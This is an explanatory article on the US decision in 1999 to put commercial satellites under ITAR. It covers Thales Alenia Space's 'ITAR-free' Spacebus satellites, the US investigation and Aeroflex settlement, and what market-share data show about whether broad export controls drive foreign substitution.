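# "ITAR-free" European satellites and the argument that broad export controls spur substitution

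## How US arms-export rules came to cover commercial satellites

"ITAR-free" satellites are commercial satellites whose makers say they contain no parts subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US State Department's export rules for military items. In March 1999 the United States put all commercial satellites and their parts under those rules. From 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, marketed satellites as ITAR-free, and some of them flew on Chinese rockets, which satellites with ITAR parts could not use. US investigators later found controlled American parts in satellites sold as ITAR-free. Critics of broad export controls often cite the episode as proof that such controls push foreign buyers and rivals to replace American technology, and the same argument is now made about AI chips.

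### Two sets of export rules

The US controls sensitive exports under two sets of rules. The ITAR applies to everything on the US Munitions List, which has a section for satellites, Category XV. "Dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses, fall under the Commerce Department's looser Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items that need particular attention are on the EAR's Commerce Control List.

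The House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, a chapter of the 1999 congressional inquiry usually called the Cox Report, describes how the two systems worked in the late 1990s. For a seller the main differences were these:

| | ITAR (State Department) | EAR (Commerce Department) |
|---|---|---|
| Before applying | The exporter must register, and State checks the name with law enforcement | No such registration |
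| Who can block a sale | State and Defense each have a veto | Five agencies take part; none has a veto, but each can appeal |
| Waiting time | A goal of 90 working days for satellites, set in 1999 | A limit of 90 days, down from 120 before December 1995 |
| Equivalent goods on sale abroad | No bearing on the decision | Can be grounds for lifting the control |
| American parts in a foreign product | US approval needed, however small the share | Depends on the American share of the content |
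| China | No exports without a presidential waiver | Case by case, though American satellites bound for Chinese rockets still needed a waiver |

For most sellers, the ITAR meant delay more than refusal. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), a survey-based study of the American space industry, found that under 1 percent of ITAR applications were denied between 2003 and 2006. But the average wait for a technical assistance agreement, the approval an American company needs before its engineers can share controlled know-how with foreigners, had grown to more than three months. Under the EAR, a company licensed to export a satellite could generally keep discussing it with the foreign customer without seeking further approval.

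Commerce and State also disagreed about the purpose of export controls. If customers can buy an equivalent part in France or Japan, Commerce may decide that controlling the American one is pointless. William Lowell, who ran State's licensing office, told the House Select Committee that the ITAR has no provision for this. The US government may want to preserve a technological lead, or keep certain countries from getting military technology from the United States even if foreign suppliers would sell it to them.

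### From State to Commerce and back

The United States has generally regulated commercial satellites as defense articles since 1976, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let American-built satellites fly on Chinese rockets, which were cheap and available, if China agreed to protect the technology, price launches fairly and accept liability for accidents. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, Congress suspended these launches and all exports of Munitions List items to China, but allowed the President to waive the ban in the national interest. Kan (2003), in *China*, a chronology for the Congressional Research Service, counts 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects, with the last waiver issued in February 1998.

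Meanwhile, control over satellite exports was gradually shifting to Commerce. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush directed State to take dual-use goods off the Munitions List unless national security required keeping them there, and in October 1992 some communications satellites moved to Commerce. A satellite stayed with State if it had any of nine features, including resistance to jamming, links to other satellites, and radiation-hardened chips, which are built to keep working under the radiation in space. These criteria became outdated. In 1990 only military satellites needed links to one another, but a few years later companies were planning civilian phone networks that depended on them.

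In October 1995 the heads of Hughes, Loral and Lockheed Martin wrote to President Clinton that the Munitions List left American companies "at a distinct disadvantage in global markets." Secretary of State Warren Christopher opposed a full transfer of communications satellites to the Commerce Department's control. Clinton decided in favor of Commerce in March 1996, with an appeal procedure that seems to have satisfied Christopher, and the remaining communications satellites moved to Commerce that October.

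The 1996 transfer was incomplete, because numerous components stayed with the State Department if the exporter shipped them separately and not as part of a satellite launch package. A European manufacturer buying American parts was buying such separate shipments, so it probably got less relief in 1996, and less of a shock in 1999, than an American company exporting whole satellites.

### Intelsat 708 and the Cox Report

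On February 15, 1996, a month before Clinton's decision, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket tipped over at lift-off and hit a hillside 22 seconds later. It was carrying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite built by Loral. This was the third Long March failure in 38 months with an American-built satellite aboard. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover further launches, so China's state launch company asked a Loral vice-president to chair one. He recruited engineers from Loral and Hughes, along with several outside experts.

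The Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in the inner frame of the rocket's guidance unit. The reviewers thought this did not explain the flight data. They named two other possible locations for the fault and recommended testing all three. In May 1996, a Loral engineer faxed their report to China without first showing it to any US agency. The Chinese ran the tests, dropped their original explanation and traced the failure to one of the two locations the reviewers had named.

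China builds its Long March rockets and its long-range missiles from closely related designs, so advice on making one more reliable may help the other. The Defense Department concluded that Loral and Hughes had performed a defense service without a license by giving such advice. Loral insisted that its staff had acted in good faith. It is less clear how much the advice helped China's missile force. According to Kan's summary, the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information could improve future missiles. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing for $32 million in 2003.

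Hughes had also investigated an earlier failure, the loss of its Apstar-2 satellite in January 1995. The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* recounts that Commerce cleared the analysis for release under a 1994 license. But State's licensing office later found that Hughes's discussions with the Chinese had significantly improved their launch program.

The Intelsat 708 crash, the review and the fax all came before October 1996, and the State Department issued Loral's licenses for the launch. People often place these events after the 1996 transfer of satellites to Commerce. In the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Export Controls on Satellite Technology* (2009), the record of a hearing, the chairman, Brad Sherman, says that the breach came soon after the transfer, and Hoffner also puts the crash after it. Apstar-2 is a better example of lax control at Commerce, because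 the engineers in the Intelsat 708 case broke the ITAR while it applied to them.

The affair became a scandal in April 1998, when the *New York Times* reported on the criminal investigation of the two companies. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox. Before the committee finished its work, Congress passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999, which sent satellites back to State. Clinton signed it on October 17, 1998. The committee completed its classified report around the turn of the year, the transfer took effect on March 15, 1999, and a declassified version of the report was published on May 25. The U.S. Air Force study is therefore wrong to describe the transfer as a result of the Cox Report, although the same scandal produced both. The report accused Hughes and Loral of giving China missile design information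 without the required licenses, and described a Chinese effort over at least twenty years to acquire advanced American technology.

The act covered all satellites and related items, whoever the customer was. It required government monitoring of foreign launches and a license for any investigation of a failed launch. Launches by NATO members and other major allies were exempt from these extra requirements, but an American part shipped to France still needed a license under the ITAR.

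Section 1513 also took away the President's power to move satellites off the Munitions List. Clinton signed the bill, though he said he "strongly opposed" the transfer. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites and their parts became the only dual-use goods that the law itself required the government to treat as arms. Easing the control on them took an act of Congress, even after the technology became commonplace, whereas the President could ease controls on other dual-use goods.

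China had received advice about a rocket, but Congress responded much more broadly, by controlling every component of every satellite. Sherman compared this to closing a barn door after the horse has gone, and closing only the door it used. At the same hearing, Larry Wortzel of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, who wanted satellites to stay on the Munitions List, said he knew of no case of the Chinese violating the integrity of a satellite sent to them for launch.

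### What one American chip does to a European satellite

Suppose a French company builds a $200 million communications satellite for an operator in Indonesia. Every part is European except one radiation-hardened chip, bought from an American supplier for $10,000. The operator wants to launch from China.

An American supplier needs a State Department license to send a chip on the Munitions List to a French satellite maker. Under the see-through rule, which the State Department called a "look-through" policy, the chip keeps its Munitions List status inside the satellite, and the whole satellite needs US approval before it can go to another country. Moving it to a Chinese launch site therefore counts as sending a US munition to China, which requires a presidential waiver. No President issued one in the five years after February 1998, and from September 2001 separate sanctions over Chinese missile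 sales also blocked such launches, so the satellite had to fly on another rocket.

In 2009, Patricia Cooper, then president of the Satellite Industry Association, gave the House Committee on Foreign Affairs rough launch prices of $80 million for a Western rocket and $40 million for a Chinese one. She also thought 5 to 10 percent was about right for the extra cost of an ITAR-free satellite. On those figures, the Indonesian operator would pay $10 million to $20 million more for a satellite without the chip but save $40 million on the launch, leaving it $20 million to $30 million ahead. For a $500 million satellite, the result would range from a $15 million gain to a $10 million loss. Price alone therefore does not always favor an ITAR-free satellite, though Cooper pointed out that operators also care about how soon they can launch.

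The result could be quite different under the EAR. Under Commerce's de minimis rule, US control over a foreign product depends on its percentage of American content. The chip makes up 0.005 percent of the satellite's price, and a share that small often leaves the product outside US control. There are exceptions, including an important one for China in the rules that replaced the ITAR for most commercial satellites in 2014.

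The see-through rule also gives manufacturers an incentive to replace all of their American parts or none. If a manufacturer replaces 90 percent of them, the remaining 10 percent still bring the whole satellite under US control. A de minimis rule, by contrast, lets the manufacturer keep buying American parts up to the threshold. For a long time this incentive hardly mattered because, as Cooper testified, virtually every satellite in the world contained something under the ITAR and no manufacturer could offer an alternative.

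### The substitution argument

Substitution means replacing controlled goods with goods from suppliers the controls don't cover. One way to do this is design-out, which means changing a product so that it no longer needs the controlled supplier's parts. The claim that the ITAR caused substitution on a large scale has four steps, each of which can be checked against evidence.

1. **The control burdens allied buyers.** Denials need not be common. Long waits and uncertainty are enough, provided they fall on customers in countries that the United States has no wish to deprive.
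2. **Those buyers pay to avoid it.** Complaints cost nothing, so the evidence to look for is a higher price for ITAR-free goods, or money spent on developing replacement parts. Motive matters as well: an operator who pays extra in order to use a Chinese rocket wants a cheap launch, and may not mind American paperwork at all.
3. **Foreign suppliers gain scale.** A handful of satellites without American parts does not make an industry. European parts makers need repeat orders, enough of them to bring down costs and win customers who never cared about the ITAR.
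4. **The controlling country loses sales and leverage, while the target still gets the goods.** This requires American companies to have lost business they would otherwise have won, and China to have obtained comparable satellites anyway.

The Departments of Defense and State endorsed most of this argument in 2012. They wrote that strict controls would not stop other countries from developing space systems. Instead, foreign buyers would avoid American parts, and Washington would know less about what those countries were building. The government normally learns from license applications who is buying what.

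Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The U.S. Air Force study relied mainly on 202 responses from American space companies, which would benefit from looser rules, and it therefore says only that the ITAR has "reportedly" encouraged other nations to build their own industries. Hoffner doubts that the ITAR contributed much, because Europe and China had their own military and economic reasons to develop space technology. If the ITAR was such a strong incentive, it is hard to see why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when the same controls applied. But the incentive may have been weaker then, because the United States had not yet allowed and then blocked Chinese launches of Western satellites.

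Someone who shares Lowell's view could accept that allied buyers left, European suppliers grew and American companies lost money, and still defend the control if it kept China from getting something it could not buy elsewhere. Sales figures cannot settle this disagreement, because that defense depends on whether the satellites China could buy without American parts were as good as the ones with American parts that it could not buy.

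## The ITAR-free satellites, the US investigation and the 2013 settlement

Alcatel Space and its successors were the only Western manufacturers to sell complete satellites as ITAR-free. In 2001, Alcatel announced that it would offer a special ITAR-free version of its large geostationary satellite, the Spacebus 4000, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010). Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator.

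The company changed its name twice while it was selling ITAR-free satellites. It was still a subsidiary of the telecoms group Alcatel in April 2005, when SpaceRef published *Successful launch of Alcatel Apstar VI communications satellite from China*. Later that year it merged with the Italian firm Alenia Spazio to form Alcatel Alenia Space. In 2007 the French defense group Thales bought Alcatel's share, and the company became Thales Alenia Space, with Thales holding 67 percent and Italy's Finmeccanica 33 percent. Hoffner incorrectly dates the Thales takeover to 2005.

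"ITAR-free" meant that a satellite contained no parts on the Munitions List, though the FAA and some press reports took it to mean no American parts at all. An early 2012 editorial in the trade newspaper SpaceNews pointed out that American parts not on the list could stay in the satellite without making the label false. Thales could therefore keep buying from an American supplier if the supplier certified that the part fell under the EAR.

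### Replacing the parts

Thales refused to give US investigators a full parts list, and few of the replacements are publicly known. The best documented replacement is the star tracker, a camera that uses the positions of the stars to determine which way a satellite is pointing. The French company Sodern made two models of the same design. The SED 16 had a processor and other parts from Sodern's usual American subcontractors, while the SED 26 had no American parts. Both flew on Alcatel satellites in early 2005, the SED 16 for an American operator and the SED 26 on Apstar 6, the first ITAR-free satellite.

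Sodern needed the SED 26 for a Chinese launch, but by June 2005 it was planning to sell it much more widely. Its managers told SpaceNews that under the ITAR it could not stock up on American processors, because it could not place an order until it knew the final customer and the launch company. Orders for space parts are small, so keeping one set of suppliers was also cheaper than keeping two. Sodern's chief executive, Franck Poirrier, therefore expected to drop the SED 16. This is some of the best evidence in the affair for the substitution argument. American suppliers stood to lose orders for satellites that had nothing to do with China, and delay was a large part of the reason.

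Choi (2007), in *China Launches New Communications Satellite*, reported that Thales officials put the extra cost of an ITAR-free satellite at about 6 percent. American suppliers had the advantage of production lines already running and costs in dollars rather than euros. SpaceNews reported that the Hong Kong operator APT agreed to pay about €125 million (roughly $180 million) for its Apstar 7 satellite and related services. At 6 percent, the premium was perhaps $10 million. The FAA estimated that a Chinese launch cost $15 million to $45 million less than one on Europe's Ariane 5 or Russia's Proton. A buyer that chose an ITAR-free satellite and a Chinese launch would therefore save $5 million to $35 million, before any extra insurance.

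Thales could have reduced the premium by making every Spacebus ITAR-free. In 2007 it said it did not intend to, because its alternative suppliers would have struggled to raise output quickly.

### Ten satellites

The company built ten satellites that it, the FAA or the trade press described as ITAR-free.

| Satellite | Customer | Rocket | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apstar 6 | APT, Hong Kong | Long March | April 2005 |
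| Chinasat 6B | ChinaSatcom, China | Long March | July 2007 |
| Rascom-QAF 1 | RascomStar-QAF, Africa | Ariane 5 | December 2007 |
| Chinasat 9 | ChinaSatcom, China | Long March | June 2008 |
| Palapa-D | Indosat, Indonesia | Long March | August 2009 (partial launch failure) |
| W3B | Eutelsat, France | Ariane 5 | October 2010 (lost to a fuel leak) |
| W3C | Eutelsat, France | Long March | 2011 |
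| Apstar 7 | APT, Hong Kong | Long March | 2012 |
| Apstar 7B | APT, Hong Kong | Long March | 2012 |
| TurkmenAlem 52E | Turkmenistan and Monaco | Falcon 9 | April 2015 |

Seven of the company's ITAR-free satellites flew on Chinese rockets. In early 2012 the company told Reuters that it had sold eight, apparently leaving out the two launched on Ariane 5. The FAA also counted ten ITAR-free satellites, but its count covered launches between 2005 and September 2010 and included five that China had built. Those ten made up 9 percent of the geostationary communications satellites launched in that period, so the European-built ones made up less than 5 percent.

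Half of the satellites in the table went to operators in China and Hong Kong. According to the FAA, Chinese operators could use only Long March rockets, which ruled out ITAR parts. Eutelsat was the one major Western customer. Its chief executive said the Chinese would clear their schedule to launch his satellite on time, a guarantee he could not get from the European launch company Arianespace. Eutelsat also wanted the lower price, and neither motive had much to do with US export licensing. The FAA reports that Arabsat and Telesat Canada had mentioned the ITAR as a factor in their purchasing, but neither bought one of these satellites.

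Arianespace objected strongly to Eutelsat's choice, and in 2009 its chief executive complained to the French president that the decision would lend credibility to Chinese rockets. The ITAR had benefited Arianespace by keeping most Western satellites off its cheapest competitor's rockets. Antonio Fabrizi, director of launchers at the European Space Agency (ESA), called this "a paradox" in an interview with SpaceNews.

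### Public money for European parts

Sodern designed out American parts for its own commercial reasons, but European governments were also paying for replacements. In 2004 ESA's member states agreed on the European Component Initiative, which funds work to develop European electronic parts for satellites. ESA's *European Component Initiative (ECI)* gives export restrictions as one of the reasons. Another was quality control, because ESA's engineers could not open an American part that fell under the ITAR and so could not properly investigate a failure in orbit.

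The industry association Eurospace estimated that American parts made up 75 percent of the electronics in an average European satellite in 2006 and 60 percent by early 2013, SpaceNews reported. Japanese suppliers gained about 5 of the 15 percentage points that American suppliers lost. The size of the American decline is uncertain, because other estimates were lower. In SpaceNews' *But Some Components Will Continue To Be Imported*, published between those two dates, the technology chiefs of Thales Alenia Space and Astrium put the share of all foreign parts, including American ones, at only 50 to 60 percent.

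The years before 2006 are more of a problem for the substitution argument. By ESA's account, the number of European parts in European satellites fell for a decade until 2006, when the initiative reversed the decline. That decade includes the first seven years after satellites went back under the ITAR. If the burden of American rules had been enough to make manufacturers switch, the number should have started rising earlier. Some of the delay may be due to development time, because a new space component commonly takes ten years to develop.

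ESA was spending only about €10 million a year on the initiative in 2013, roughly the value of the electronic parts in one satellite. When ESA asked European companies whether it should develop large unfolding antennas, they said they would sell too few to justify paying even part of the cost. Eutelsat bought such an antenna from Harris, in Florida. Astrium also kept buying major subsystems from American suppliers.

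European component policy has nevertheless continued after the end of the ITAR-free Spacebus. Small suppliers came to depend on it, which makes it hard to end. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the European Commission still told applicants to show that their products and supply chains were free of restrictions such as the ITAR.

### The State Department's inquiry

The State Department opened its inquiry into Thales in May 2008, according to The Washington Times (2011). Thales was making both ordinary and ITAR-free satellites at the time. Between 1999 and 2008, the US government had approved nearly 60 licenses and agreements, worth about $42 million, for American hardware and technology for the Spacebus 3000 and 4000 series. One possibility was that licensed parts had ended up in the ITAR-free satellites.

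In June 2008 the US embassy in Paris sent the company a letter under Blue Lantern, the State Department program that checks what has become of exported defense goods. The embassy asked for an account of the ITAR parts supplied for the Spacebus 4000, along with specifications and detailed parts lists for Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B and Chinasat 9. It warned that the answer would affect future license applications.

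*Cablegate* (2008), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in Paris that WikiLeaks later made public, records Thales's reply. The company agreed to account for the licensed parts and describe the satellites in broad terms, but refused to hand over the specifications or parts lists. It cited commercial confidentiality and a French "blocking statute" of 1980, which forbids anyone to disclose commercial or technical documents that could serve as evidence in foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. Thales also offered the findings of an American law firm that had reviewed how it stored and selected ITAR parts and was largely satisfied.

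By 2012 Thales was saying that it had fully answered the State Department's initial inquiry, and that the department had then broadened its demands to include complete designs and parts lists. The cable does not support this account very well, because the embassy had already asked for them in its June 2008 letter.

In December 2011 three senior House Republicans wrote to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to ask when the State Department would act. Unnamed officials told the Washington Times that political appointees were holding up penalties because they feared undermining the administration's plan to loosen export controls. On January 24, 2012, the department urged Thales to hand over more data. If Thales did not comply within 30 days, the department would consider refusing the export licenses that Thales's American suppliers needed.

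In Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite*, the export lawyer Clif Burns noted that a ban would hurt those suppliers as well. But Thales had much more at stake than its sales to China. It still needed American parts for all its other satellites, so selling a few as ITAR-free had given it little protection from Washington.

### The Aeroflex settlement

The investigation led to a settlement in August 2013 with Aeroflex of Plainview, New York, an American supplier that made radiation-hardened electronics, rather than with Thales. The State Department alleged 158 violations of the Arms Export Control Act and the ITAR, and Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty. The department suspended half on condition that Aeroflex spend the money on approved compliance measures. Aeroflex also had to engage a special compliance official and pay for two audits.

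The US State Department's *State Department Concludes Settlement of Export Violations* (2013) says that the alleged violations dated from 1999 to 2009 and that Aeroflex had voluntarily disclosed nearly all of them. They extended well beyond Thales, and the law firm BakerHostetler's summary, *State Department Consent Agreements with Aeroflex, Inc. and Meggitt-USA, Inc*, mentions unlicensed exports to 30 countries.

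Only a small part of the case concerns the Spacebus 4000. In October 2009, Aeroflex told State that it had shipped 100 custom chips to France for this satellite between 2001 and 2003, SpaceNews reported. They were radiation-hardened gate arrays, which are chips with a standard layout that the maker adapts for a particular customer. The chips were later launched into orbit from China. State alleged that they harmed national security by giving China "a more reliable satellite capability."

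Hoffner concludes that the Spacebus 4000 was never ITAR-free. The dates are consistent with this, since the chips reached France before the first launch in 2005, but 100 chips are not enough to show that every satellite in the series carried them.

### Were the chips always controlled?

Aeroflex had believed that its chips fell under the EAR, and the Commerce Department had apparently agreed. Category XV of the Munitions List covered radiation-hardened chips that met all five of its technical criteria, and the disputed chips met only one. When Aeroflex asked Commerce to classify the chips, Commerce put them in EAR99, the class for goods that fall under the EAR but are not on the Commerce Control List. Exporters can usually ship such goods without a license.

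State relied on a catch-all in the same category for parts "specifically designed or modified" for spacecraft, which could cover a chip even if it failed the five-part test. State also said that Aeroflex had asked the wrong department, because only State can decide whether something is on the Munitions List. It wrote in its charging letter that a Commerce classification "is not a jurisdictional determination" (quoted in ICPA's *The DDTC-Aeroflex Inc. Settlement*, 2013). Aeroflex had once asked State about a satellite chip and learned that the ITAR covered it, but failed to apply the ruling to similar products.

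Burns thought that State was misreading Category XV. For most of the chips, he wrote on Export Law Blog, State had shown only that they were used on satellites, not that they were designed for them. This seems right, because if use were enough, any chip that flew on a satellite would be under the ITAR and the five-part test would hardly matter for satellite chips. But Burns accepted that State had a point about the Spacebus chips, which Aeroflex had programmed specifically for that satellite. His criticism weakens much of the case against Aeroflex, but it does not show that the Spacebus was ITAR-free.

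Thales issued a statement on August 9, 2013, the day State announced the settlement. The company said that since about 2000 some American suppliers had misclassified ITAR parts as commercial or dual-use. It added that State had found the suppliers responsible for any violations and considered Thales's compliance program effective.

SpaceNews described this as an about-face. Thales had complained for years that the State Department kept adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to stop it from selling satellites to China, and ESA officials had recently made the same complaint. Astrium's technology chief had said that parts were moved onto the list although their characteristics had not changed.

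The two explanations conflict unless they concern different parts, because a part that State added to the list later was not misclassified when Thales bought it. The evidence favors misclassification for the custom Aeroflex chips but is less clear for other parts. In January 2014 another American chipmaker, Intersil (2014), told customers that a government decision had transferred a list of its space chips from Commerce's jurisdiction to State's, and called the decision "broad brush." That June it agreed to pay $10 million over exports it had made in the belief that its chips were under Commerce, SpaceNews reported. A change that State regarded as correcting a mistake could easily look to a customer like an addition to the list. Thales also needed State's goodwill for future licenses, so its statement is weak evidence that its earlier complaint was wrong.

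### The Turkmenistan satellite

Thales signed an agreement in December 2011 to launch Turkmenistan's first communications satellite on a Long March, according to Aviation Week's *Chinese Long March To Loft First Turkmenistan Telecom Satellite*. Thales then learned that it could no longer send some of the satellite's American parts to China. According to SpaceNews (2015), it stopped promoting the ITAR-free design and hired the American company SpaceX for the launch. The switch became public in June 2013, two months before the settlement. The satellite reached orbit on a Falcon 9 on April 27, 2015, after three months in storage waiting for the rocket.

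In this case China lost a launch because of the ITAR and an American company got it, the opposite of what the substitution argument predicts. SpaceX may have been a strong candidate anyway. Todd notes in *Turkmenistan NSSC comsat launch order goes to SpaceX (again)* that a Falcon 9 launch had been under discussion in late 2010, before the Chinese booking.

The affair weakens the argument that broad export controls spur substitution, but does not refute it. European companies did try to design out American parts. Sodern succeeded with its star tracker, but Thales did not remove every controlled part from its satellite. Thales believed it was allowed to buy the remaining American chips and had little reason to look for replacements, so their presence does not show that Europe could not have made them. Its decision in 2013 is better evidence. When Thales learned that the State Department considered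 some of the remaining American parts off limits, it gave up the product instead of replacing them. Replacing them was probably a poor investment, because developing a component could take up to ten years and only ten of the satellites had been sold since 2001.

The episode does not do much to support the case for the control either. Radiation-hardened American chips flew on satellites launched from China, and the State Department learned about the Spacebus shipment because Aeroflex reported it, years after the chips had left the country.

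Thales Alenia Space still buys American parts on a large scale. In April 2026 it said it was spending more than $100 million a year in the United States and did not expect to reduce its American content in the near term, according to de Selding, in *Thales Alenia Space*. It described US export rules as a risk it had learned to deal with.

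## US market share, lost sales and the 2014 rule change

If the ITAR drove customers away, American companies should have lost business after March 1999, when satellites returned to the State Department. Critics of the rules usually point to a fall in market share. According to the U.S. Air Force study, American companies earned 63 percent of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 1996–98, 52 percent in 1999–2001 and 42 percent in 2002–06. The study also counted satellites by launch, which gives a different picture:

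| US share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

The American share of all commercial communications satellites fell by 19 percentage points, but the share of geostationary ones fell by only 10. The difference comes from the phone networks that American companies built in low orbit in the late 1990s. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, by Hoffner's count. These networks raised the American total for a few years, until the launches stopped.

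Geostationary satellites are a better guide, because operators around the world keep replacing them. About 19 a year went up between 2005 and 2010, judging by the FAA's figures on ITAR-free launches. At that rate, 10 percentage points of market share over five years is roughly ten satellites.

The dates are a bigger problem for the critics' argument. A large satellite usually takes at least three years from order to launch, and in the revenue series sales are counted in the year of launch. Revenue for 1999–2001 therefore came mostly from satellites ordered in 1996–98, many of them while Commerce was in charge. In the study's yearly figures, the American share was 40 percent in 2001 ($3.8 billion of $9.5 billion) and still about 42 percent in 2006. Customers probably ordered most of the 2001 satellites around 1998, before the ITAR applied again. The new rules could have delayed American satellites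 already on order, but they do not explain why customers had ordered so many elsewhere.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, ran an independent test. For *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues (2008) built a database of satellite sales, launches and subcontracts from 1995 to 2006. The American share of the geostationary market fell from 68 percent in 1995–99 to 58 percent in 2000–06, while the European share rose from 19 to 28 percent. But annual shares can swing widely because so few satellites launch each year. The American share of revenue, for example, rose from 37 percent in 2005 to 75 percent in 2006.

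Many satellite customers bought from manufacturers in their own region both before and after 1999. Telesat of Canada was the only major customer to leave American manufacturers for good. It had bought fifteen satellites from them before 1999, but it bought its next three from Astrium and told the American seller that export controls were the reason. Arabsat also blamed the ITAR, although it had never bought an American satellite.

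Van Atta and colleagues found "little quantitative evidence" that the controls had hurt American prime contractors, the companies that sell whole satellites. They saw no loss of American component sales in Europe after 1999, and thought those sales had been small to begin with. Such small sales are hard to reconcile with Eurospace's estimate that most of the electronics in European satellites were still American in 2006. The database tracked subcontracts, so it may have missed purchases of individual chips. Van Atta and colleagues also warned that the longest licensing delays were too recent to show up in the data. Despite finding little evidence of lost sales, they thought the controls had probably spurred foreign governments to develop their own industries.

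### Lost sales

For the 2007 study, Commerce sent a compulsory questionnaire to 274 companies and business units, and nearly three-quarters replied. They reported losing $2.35 billion in sales to ITAR licensing in 2003–06, an average of $588 million a year. This was about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but 17 percent of its foreign sales.

Few of these losses came from license refusals. The yearly refusal rates in the U.S. Air Force study ranged from 0.8 to 1.4 percent, slightly higher than its summary suggests. Delays mattered more, and the average wait for a technical assistance agreement doubled from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The refusal rate also leaves out companies that did not apply, and 16 percent of companies said they had decided not to apply for licenses in future.

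Compliance costs were heaviest for small suppliers. These costs were nearly 8 percent of foreign sales at companies making simpler parts and materials, compared with about 1 percent at the prime contractors.

The industry's estimate was much higher. In a statement reproduced in Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012), the Aerospace Industries Association put the loss at $21 billion in satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, along with about 9,000 jobs a year. The revenue loss averages $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the survey's figure, even though the survey also covered other space products.

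By the 2007 study's figures, American companies would have had about $14 billion more revenue over 1999–2006, or $1.8 billion a year, if they had kept their 63 percent share. The association's estimate of losses from the ITAR is about as high, which would mean that other causes, such as the end of the phone networks, accounted for almost none of the shortfall.

Commerce later ran a much larger survey, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). It drew 3,780 replies, 995 of them from organizations that used the export control system for space products or services. About 35 percent of those 995 reported losing sales to foreign competitors in 2009–12. Respondents chose their losses from ranges, and the Bureau added up the low and high ends to get a total of between $988 million and $2 billion. Most of the losses were under $2 million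 each, but two organizations each reported more than $100 million, together at least a fifth of the lower total.

The new estimate works out at $250 million to $500 million a year, less than the $588 million reported for 2003–06 even though many more organizations replied. The problem may have eased, but the questions in the two surveys differed slightly.

Hoffner counts 257 respondents who said that American controls had led foreign organizations to design out or avoid American products, and 223 who said the controls had encouraged foreign rivals to offer ITAR-free ones. Both numbers are approximate, because some other figures in his table are higher than those in the survey's own text. For example, his table shows 23 respondents moving production or research abroad, while the text gives 19.

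The written comments show how sales were lost. A Canadian company wanted to buy magnets for satellite products and told the American seller that the magnets were not controlled. The seller found the rules hard to decipher and turned the order down. Another respondent said that European companies, afraid of the ITAR, asked local suppliers to design similar products, which those suppliers could then sell worldwide, including in the United States, and so benefit from larger production runs. This fits the substitution argument, though it is one American company's account of its competitors.

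The surveys could overstate lost sales, because a company that loses a contract may not know why and may find it more comfortable to blame export controls than a rival's better price. They could also understate them, because companies cannot count the foreign customers who never asked for a quote. The surveys are fairly good evidence that American exporters lost some sales because of the ITAR, since so many companies described specific problems, but weak evidence of how much they lost.

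### Objections to the market-share evidence

In 2020 Hoffner made five objections to the claim that ITAR-free satellites were pushing American companies out of the market. The best known is that the studies stopped too early. By 2009 the American share of revenue was already returning to its pre-1999 level, and it reached 69 percent in 2013, with the ITAR still in force.

This counts against any claim of permanent damage. However, the revenue series includes government satellites, so a few expensive American military satellites can raise the US share even if no foreign customers come back.

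A critic of the ITAR can also reply that the share would have been higher still under looser rules, which Hoffner concedes is possible. But a critic who discounts a rising share in this way cannot rely much on a falling share as evidence for the theory.

He also objects to using 1996–98 as the baseline. Because of the lag between order and launch, customers had ordered many of those satellites while the State Department still controlled them, so the usual comparison is largely between two periods of ITAR control. He is right, but control was looser in the early 1990s, when presidents still granted waivers for Chinese launches and Commerce already handled some communications satellites.

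His third objection is that the studies ignore the dot-com crash and the 2001 recession. World satellite manufacturing revenue hardly changed, averaging $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06, so a shrinking market does not explain the fall in the American share. But the crash hit American customers especially hard. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a large network.

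Hoffner also points out that almost nobody was selling ITAR-free satellites by the time the rules changed in 2014, because Thales had abandoned the line. They could still have hurt American manufacturers while they were on sale. However, only one ITAR-free satellite, Apstar 6, was launched before 2007, so these satellites cannot explain the fall in market share that the 2007 study measured. If the ITAR contributed to that fall, it was mainly by sending customers such as Telesat to ordinary European satellites, which still contained American parts.

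Finally, he argues that Europe and China would have expanded their space industries anyway. There is good evidence for this in Europe's case. Van Atta and colleagues say European manufacturers entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s. According to the 2007 study, European companies introduced three new satellite models in the five years to 2006, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. European governments were also investing directly in the commercial side of their manufacturers. But a government with other reasons to support its space industry may still spend more because of the ITAR, as ESA did when it paid for European parts.

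### The reform of 2013 and 2014

ITAR-free satellites probably affected American politics more than the satellite market. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cited them in 2010 as a reason to change the rules, and some congressional staff later called them the most compelling argument for reform, according to Hoffner.

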